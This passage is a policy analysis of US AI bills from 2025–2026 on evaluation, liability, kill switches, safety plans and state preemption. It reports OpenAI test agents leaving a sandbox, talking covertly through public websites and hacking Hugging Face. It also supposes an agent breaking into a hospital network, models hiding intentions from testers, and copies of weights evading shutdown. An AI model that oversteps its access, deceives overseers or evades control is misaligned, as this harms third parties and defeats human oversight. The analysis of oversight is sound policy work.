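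Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would summarize the test results and recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The secretary would also assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight or threaten humanity, and suggest whether to create a new agency or increase funding. Separately, the program would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

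The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out soon after its introduction. The *Review* also called the program "a de facto regulatory scheme", because it backs compulsory disclosure with fines, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. That could happen, but Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any licensing plan the department proposed. The lack of funding seems the more serious problem, since a department that can't hire qualified testers would learn little from a model's weights.

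### The push for a vote in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action by June 2026. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked to the 2025 text, so the letter concerned the same bill.

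The senators had changed their argument for the bill but not its terms. In 2025 they presented the program as a way to gather evidence before Congress decided how to regulate. In the letter, they wrote that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The bill fits this new argument poorly because, even if Congress had passed it that month, the department's recommendations would not have been due until September 2027. Until then, companies could have released any system as long as they cooperated with the tests.

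House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not "smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The senators also needed the Senate's usual 60 votes.

### From an investigation to a liability bill

Hawley was also investigating OpenAI by then. On September 9 he sent Sam Altman a letter about the Hugging Face attack, with 16 questions to answer by October 1. He called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behavior. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the METR review Hawley cited did not determine when OpenAI learned of that behavior.

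OpenAI's account partly supports him, because some employees had noticed an agent using a message board before the attack and others had not. That matters a great deal if the law punishes only recklessness.

OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Blumenthal sent Altman a separate letter about reports that agents had also communicated through public websites. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* mentions a German-language wiki and more than 10 other sites. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that an official at Public Citizen praised Hawley's investigation but called it "only a start" and asked for binding safeguards.

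Hawley's letter had listed legal liability for rogue AI attacks among the questions that needed answers. He gave his own answer in a Washington Post op-ed on September 29 and repeated it at a Senate hearing the next day. Under his proposal, companies would be liable for recklessly designing agents and users for recklessly deploying them, MeriTalk reported. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

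On October 1 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offenses.

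The words "had reason to know" make this broader than what Hawley described in his op-ed. A company might be guilty even if its managers never learned what some of its engineers had seen.

It is unclear whether the senators formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, mentions only an announcement.

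Hawley had introduced a similar bill in 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

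### If an agent disabled a hospital

Suppose a medical supplier tells an AI agent to find out why a hospital has not paid its bills. The agent can't log in to the hospital's accounts system, so it breaks in through a software flaw and crashes the servers. The emergency room turns patients away for three days, and the hospital loses $20 million. The agent runs on a model that is above the evaluation bill's threshold and that its developer began selling in June.

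Under the evaluation bill, the Energy Department could have tested the model in the spring and found that it breaks into networks when something blocks its task. Officials would have needed to prove only that the model's training passed the threshold, not that the model was dangerous. The developer might well have fixed the problem after reading the department's report, since few companies want to sell a product that breaks into hospital networks, but it could legally have ignored the report. After the attack, the bill would not give the hospital compensation or a new right to sue.

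The tests could also miss the behavior. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators on September 30 that models may hide their intentions from testers. He wanted Congress to require embedded evaluators like those Amodei had proposed.

The hospital could already sue the developer or the supplier for negligence, but it would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that foreseeability may become easier to argue as such incidents become more common.

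Reasonable precautions are harder to define, because the norms for AI safety are still developing. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. The hospital could make a similar argument about an agent that hacked its servers over an unpaid bill.

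The developer's contract might make the supplier "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) reports that one large provider's terms now do this. The hospital never signed that contract, so it could still sue the developer, which would probably then try to recover the money from the supplier.

A criminal case would be much harder under existing law. One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think prosecutors could plausibly use that provision against a company that disabled a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. That description fits OpenAI's test better than the supplier's ordinary use of a commercial product.

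The recklessness standard also applies only to the damage. The access itself must be intentional, and nobody at either company meant the agent to enter the hospital's network. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks into a computer. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a company's criminal liability normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

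Hawley and Murphy's bill would remove most of that difficulty for cases against developers. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the developer had reason to know its model could hack, and that it lacked reasonable safeguards. In a civil suit, the hospital would presumably have to show only that the same things were more likely than not. After the summer of 2026, any frontier developer has reason to know that its agents can hack, so the trial would mostly be about the safeguards. The developer would call experts to testify that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's.

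The case against the supplier would be weaker. The supplier knowingly ran the agent, but asking a commercial product about an unpaid bill hardly sounds reckless. It is also unclear whether the supplier or the agent would have to be reckless, and a court can't easily judge software's state of mind.

The liability bill would not require any testing before June. The attorneys general could seek a court order only if they learned of an offense or an attempted one. Otherwise, the bill relies on companies' fear of damages and prosecution. At the hearing, Hawley predicted that developers who knew they would be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models.

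The two bills would work better together. If the Energy Department had told the developer that its model breaks into networks, the department's report would be strong evidence that the developer knew, which is otherwise hard for an outsider like the hospital to get. But the hospital might never see the report, because the tests would be classified and the department would send its findings to the developer. A favorable report could also help the developer defend itself.

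Neither bill would help much if the supplier had used an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. A US fine and the hospital's damages would both be hard to collect in China, leaving the supplier as the only realistic defendant.

### Damage that no company can pay for

A leading developer could afford the hospital's $20 million, which is one reason to make developers liable even when criminals misuse their models. LawAI argues that victims will go uncompensated if they can sue only small, hostile actors with limited funds. It recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, which would make the developer pay even if it had been careful.

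But developers' funds are limited too. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk that its agents will cause $100 billion in damage to hospitals. The expected harm is $1 billion, so precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. The company can lose only its $10 billion, though, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend more than that. The incentive gets weaker relative to the harm as the possible disaster gets larger, and nobody could sue if AI killed everyone.

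At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths connected to AI cyberattacks. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they still couldn't collect money that a company doesn't have. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, which would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

Criminal penalties have the advantage that an executive can't escape prison through bankruptcy. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". The threat of prison might restrain an executive who knows the safeguards are bad, but not one who mistakenly believes they are good. For the largest harms, the government has to act before the damage happens. The evaluation bill would let it examine a dangerous model but not stop the release.

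### Hawley's reasons

Hawley told the hearing he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Three weeks earlier, he had cited Anthropic researchers' estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade, without adopting it as his own. His case for liability doesn't depend on that estimate, because AI agents have already broken into other organizations' systems.

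He compared AI agents to any other product and summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described him as pushing for strict developer liability. The bill is narrower than his principle, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay.

Hawley was also suspicious of the executives who had called for regulation. He said they warned that their products were out of control but refused responsibility for them, and that they wanted an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. He answered "no, no, no" to the exemption, to letting them write the rules and to "them colluding any further".

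Antitrust law matters here because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, and an agreement between them to slow down would limit what they produce. An antitrust exemption could make such a slowdown possible, but it could also protect the companies from new rivals. Liability avoids that risk because it applies to each company separately. For the same reason, it does little to curb the race between them, although a company that slows down may avoid some lawsuits.

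The evaluation bill fits Hawley's distrust of AI companies, since government testers would examine the models and the companies would not write the tests. The liability bill gives the companies more influence than he might like. If courts judge whether safeguards are reasonable by what the industry normally does, the leading developers will help set the standard.

### Objections from Republicans and others

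Most of the other Republicans at the September 30 hearing were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the country had to stay competitive. In these remarks, neither senator explained how liability for damage to American hospitals would help China, though the cost of lawsuits could slow some releases. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more open to new rules and asked witnesses about information sharing and incident reporting, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

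The conservative site RedState made the argument against liability more fully in *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), warning that heavy penalties would chill AI development during a contest with China. The article compares the proposal to making a carmaker pay because robbers used its car to get away. The comparison is reasonable when criminals direct an AI agent, and a careful developer should then have a good defense. It does not fit the hospital example, where nobody intended a crime and the product itself broke in.

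Some of the chilling effect would be deliberate, since Hawley wants companies to hold back agents they can't control. The stronger complaint is that "reasonable safeguards" is vague. A cautious company might delay a useful product because it can't predict what a jury will accept, while a reckless one releases its product anyway. Published federal standards would reduce that uncertainty, and the evaluation bill's tests could help officials write them.

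Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected to both of Hawley's 2025 bills because they would, it argued, set back American AI and the economy. Whether the evaluation bill would do so depends mainly on how long the tests would take. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish them, but it also doesn't require a company to wait for the results before releasing a model.

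Ohm told senators at the hearing that existing law could already support civil cases, through state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices. At least two lawsuits will test whether existing law is enough. Dickinson Wright describes a nonprofit's suit against OpenAI under California law and a suit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and Altman.

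Altman did not attend the hearing. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. The day before the hearing, AI executives had been at the White House to sign safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound, and urged his colleagues to support the evaluation bill. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

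## The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in the House

Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill would let officials examine a frontier model but not stop its release, while two bipartisan House bills would let the government stop a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. The Hugging Face attack did not inspire either bill, although OpenAI had disclosed its role in the attack two days earlier. The FRONTIER Act came out of a draft from early June, and the text of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

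### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan agreed to work with him partly because of Mythos, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered fraud, job losses and AI lessons in schools. It would have established CAISI in law and authorized $100 million a year for it, about ten times its reported budget.

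The draft's safety rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that these companies would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The federal duties and state limits would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

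The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December.

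### Safety plans and audits

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A company's duties grow with its size.

| Type of developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report serious incidents |
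| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register, undergo a yearly audit and report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safety plan is good enough |

The spending test covers laboratories that invest billions in research but sell little, which the June draft would have missed. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If someone built a dangerous model with much less computing power, for example by copying a leading one, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

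A safety plan must explain how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects their weights and decides whether to release them or use them internally. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for the plans. The government would not test any models. The company would run the tests and could publish the results on the day of release, so officials might learn of a dangerous ability when the public does. The quarterly reports on internal use could give them some earlier warning.

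The yearly audit would check whether a company did what its plan promised, so a company with a weak plan could pass. But the licensed verifier could object that the plan's tests were too easy. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say how it planned to respond. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the under secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

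The developer would choose its own verifier. To keep verifiers from going easy on clients, the bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry and requires the Commerce Department to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. That is a better safeguard than the Illinois or White House arrangements offer, but it depends on an under secretary who is willing to revoke a license.

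A larger weakness is the verifier's standard, under which a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model that would bring the economy $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass easily, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The more useful a model is, the more danger the bill allows, even though the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

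### Incident reports and emergency orders

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after it had good reason to believe one had happened. The term covers stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control (which the bill does not define), and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which it disclosed anyway within two days of the alert. It is less clear that it would have had to report the warning signs its staff saw in late May. A report then would have been much more useful, because the attack was still about six weeks away.

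The bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating either order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and willful violators could face ten years in prison.

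If the act had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have used a provisional order against Anthropic's Fable 5 instead of an export letter. He would have had to explain in writing why there was no time to warn the company, state what would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and seen all the information he relied on. But it could have challenged the order in court only on constitutional grounds until he issued a final one. The export controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could have ended before any judge reviewed it.

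The act would also be the only legal basis for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another export letter. Lutnick wrote in his letter that he feared foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, and the department could argue that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

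### What would happen to state laws

California and New York passed frontier safety laws in late 2025. The Illinois Senate passed a similar measure, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and by July Trahan's office listed it among state statutes. For example, a company that earns $1 billion a year and sells the same frontier model in all three states must publish and follow a plan that explains how it measures catastrophic risk and responds to safety incidents, according to Shaw Local. Illinois also requires an outside audit. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that all three states protect whistleblowers and require incident reports.

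The versions of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would treat these duties differently.

| State duty | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety plan | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
| Report safety incidents | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives if stricter |
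| Outside audit (Illinois) | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Survives if stricter |
| Summarize training data (a separate California law) | Blocked for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Protect minors who use AI | Mostly survives | Survives | Probably survives |

The July bill is narrower than the June draft because it blocks state rules in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. State whistleblower protections would probably survive. But the July bill also removed the three-year limit. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who wrote a frontier safety bill for his state, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticizing the June draft's three-year provision, but his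 objection applies more strongly to a bill with no limit.

The July bill prohibits states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors meant this to cover existing state laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state could still argue that a law already in force is not new.

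The override also has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its law that day, and large developers might not have to publish a plan until March 2028. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology had warned of such a gap in June, when OpenAI made a similar proposal. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) concluded that the danger is removing state law before the federal system can work. Congress could fix this by having the override begin only when the federal duties do.

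### The dispute over one national rule

Supporters of a federal override want companies to follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued on the December 1 panel that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through 50 different state laws.

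These arguments are stronger for AI laws in general than for the three state laws that the FRONTIER Act targets. Those three are very similar, and their main duties fall on companies earning over $500 million a year, which can afford the lawyers. The better argument is that ten more states could each add a different requirement. Illinois has already added an audit that the other two states did not require, and a startup coalition complained that this broke with the idea of three states following one framework.

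Opponents reply that states have acted faster than Congress. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies accountable and said that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override from the draft (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Some House Democrats also rejected the draft. Lieu and the other leaders of a Democratic commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

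Utah's experience complicates the view that states can act quickly. Fiefia's bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to a Republican leader in the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the senate let the bill die. An administration can evidently discourage state laws without an act of Congress, at least where its own party is in charge.

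### Trahan's November rewrite

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version in which federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, as the advocates' coalition had demanded in September. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not yet released the full text.

Some state laws would be easy to compare with a federal floor. Fiefia's bill gave companies 15 days to report an incident, so the federal limit of 72 hours would replace that deadline, while a state limit of 24 hours would stand. But a state law that allowed 15 days and also required companies to report near misses, which the July bill does not clearly cover, would be weaker on timing but stronger on scope. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises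 the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Unless the full text assigns that decision to someone, judges will make it, and companies may wait years for an answer.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report on two other changes. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents, which could include warnings like the ones OpenAI missed in May. They would also have to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits.

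Khan points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so an auditor would have little to check a company's claims against. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, argues that developers have long used AI to improve AI and that broad rules could treat this ordinary practice as dangerous. The employee also supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. If the definition of recursive self-improvement turned out to be too wide, a duty to disclose would do much less harm than a ban, and the disclosures might help someone write a better definition.

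Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. His hesitation makes sense because he had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for a single national standard, and a floor would give him the federal duties without that standard. The July bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan could keep the Democratic cosponsors but lose the Republican votes that would help the bill in the Senate or with the president.

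### What the Kill Switch Act requires

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do much less. It would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or shut the system down entirely. It would not require safety plans or audits, and it would leave state safety laws in place. The bill would cover only companies that offer others a system over the internet and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download would not be covered.

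The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The bill would only require the department to consider mandating the graduated response that news coverage usually describes, in which a company slows a model down, disables one of its abilities or returns to an earlier version before turning anything off. CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff, would therefore have a lot of discretion.

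The department could order a company to act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Its response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary act before any harm.

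A company under such an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators would need both to find out why a model misbehaved, and officials could inspect the company to confirm that it had complied. But the duty to preserve them begins only with the order. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and the bill does not say that it must keep its records during that time. Congress could easily close this gap by making the duty begin when the company discovers the incident.

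Lieu's main argument comes from the Fable episode. In an essay on his website, he wrote that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt around the world. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the bill a commonsense safeguard. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, opposes a moratorium but told a conference in October that developers should have a kill switch, MeriTalk reported. The idea appeals to people who disagree about most other rules, since a company would not have to change how it builds or sells a model that operates safely.

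The bill's definition of an incident is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. It includes any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover an AI office assistant that reorganizes the wrong folder. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the bill did not apply. Officials would answer that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, records Lieu saying in August that attacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent. It would be odd for the bill to leave unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face attack, the best-known of them.

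### Copies, and trouble that nobody notices

A kill switch works only on computers the developer controls. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents copied the models they ran on, so OpenAI could probably have ended the attack by stopping those models on its own machines. If a model copied its weights to rented servers in another country, the copy would keep running after the company turned off its own machines. Someone would have to find each server and persuade its owner to shut it down. Orders under the Kill Switch Act would go to the company whose system caused the incident, so the Act would not help much with that search.

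Stolen and openly published weights present the same difficulty. The FRONTIER Act reaches slightly further, because its emergency orders would also cover modified versions of a model and new models trained on its outputs. The orders would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer get around them, but a foreign thief could ignore them.

A switch could still prevent an escape if someone used it early enough. A frontier model's weights are so large that copying them takes time and leaves traces in network traffic. But the company has to be watching for those traces, and the Kill Switch Act does not require it to monitor anything.

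In July, OpenAI could have stopped its own test on any of the nine days before the alert, but it did not know it needed to. The bill counts a model's concealment of its actions as an incident, but a company can only report concealment it has discovered.

The two bills would work better together. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have to assess how well a very large developer monitors its systems, including those it uses internally. A verifier who looked at OpenAI's hacking tests in June might have found that the company was not running its monitoring software on them. That finding would have given OpenAI a chance to see the attack coming, and a tested switch would have let it respond quickly.

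Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could also do more damage than the fault that prompted the order. The bill directs the department to consider this risk. Moving customers to an earlier version would often be sensible, but it would not work if that version had the same fault.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft

The companies these bills would regulate also wrote their own proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, two days before the Great American AI Act appeared. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois measures nationwide and then override the states. Companies would publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits, and a stronger CAISI would evaluate each frontier model before release.

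That last requirement goes beyond the FRONTIER Act, which leaves testing to the developers and their verifiers. But Khan found that CAISI could not block a release under the blueprint, whatever it found. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed center would have little influence. The evaluation would still have some value, because a company that ignored a written warning would look very bad in court after a disaster. OpenAI's blueprint supported liability for severe harms, but Khan notes that it did so in a single principle and left Congress to work out the standard.

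Khan also questions whether private auditors are needed. She argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of licensed firms. This is also a reasonable challenge to the FRONTIER Act. The government would have to compete for staff with laboratories that pay far more, but so would the private verifiers.

Anthropic took a different position eight days after OpenAI. Its June framework compared AI to aviation and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress, a confidential draft that Politico published on October 16, was more cautious. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, presumably the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety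 bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The advocates were right on both points. If no agency decided who was qualified, a company could look for a lenient evaluator, although evaluators could start work sooner without waiting for licenses. The court requirement matters more. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model immediately and defend the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge first, while the model kept running. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they would have to assess technical evidence that the government might have just received.

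Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because the government had taken the company's models offline in June without publishing any evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could do so again for up to 45 days with almost no court review. Congress could meet both concerns by letting the secretary act immediately and requiring a judge to review the order within a week or so.

The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

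Amodei's November 30 outline moved back toward the company's June position. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the outline includes independent testing, with government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. OpenAI's blueprint would have the government measure recursive self-improvement, and Trahan's rewrite would have companies disclose it, but neither would require a waiting period.

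## The failed Senate talks and the voluntary accord of September 2026

While the House bills waited for hearings, three senators were privately negotiating a bill that might have let the government block the release of a frontier model. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had worked together on an AI accountability bill that cleared committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz of Texas joined them because he chairs the Commerce Committee, where the new bill would probably get its first vote. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

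Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had given the negotiators feedback earlier, but Roll Call reported that she was not part of the talks in mid-September.

### A draft that nobody published

The senators had released no text when the talks stalled. Most of what outsiders know comes from a September 11 Reuters report that cited four unnamed sources: two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms they described.

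The bill would have imposed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged those decisions in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. Negotiators reportedly considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was meeting its duty and send in auditors. This would have been important because courts usually consider a duty of care only after somebody has been hurt.

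The negotiators confirmed less than this on the record. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If he meant that literally, the bill would not have covered AI agents breaking into other people's computers, the danger that had alarmed Congress all summer. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

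Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who was reviewing the bill in mid-September, described something much weaker than a power to block releases. He told Reuters that a lot of it concerned the "after-action report", or disclosure after an incident, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. The negotiators may have dropped the blocking power within a few days, or it may have been only one of the options they were considering. Reuters' sources had said that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

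The role of the courts was also unclear. Cruz later told the Senate that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He may have meant only the right to challenge a decision, as Reuters described, or that officials would have to convince a judge before they blocked anything, as in the draft that Anthropic circulated. During a six-month case, a model would be off the market if officials could block it first, but on sale if they needed a judge's approval.

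### Why the talks stalled

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties had not agreed on the bill and a committee could now take it up only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that", although he had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

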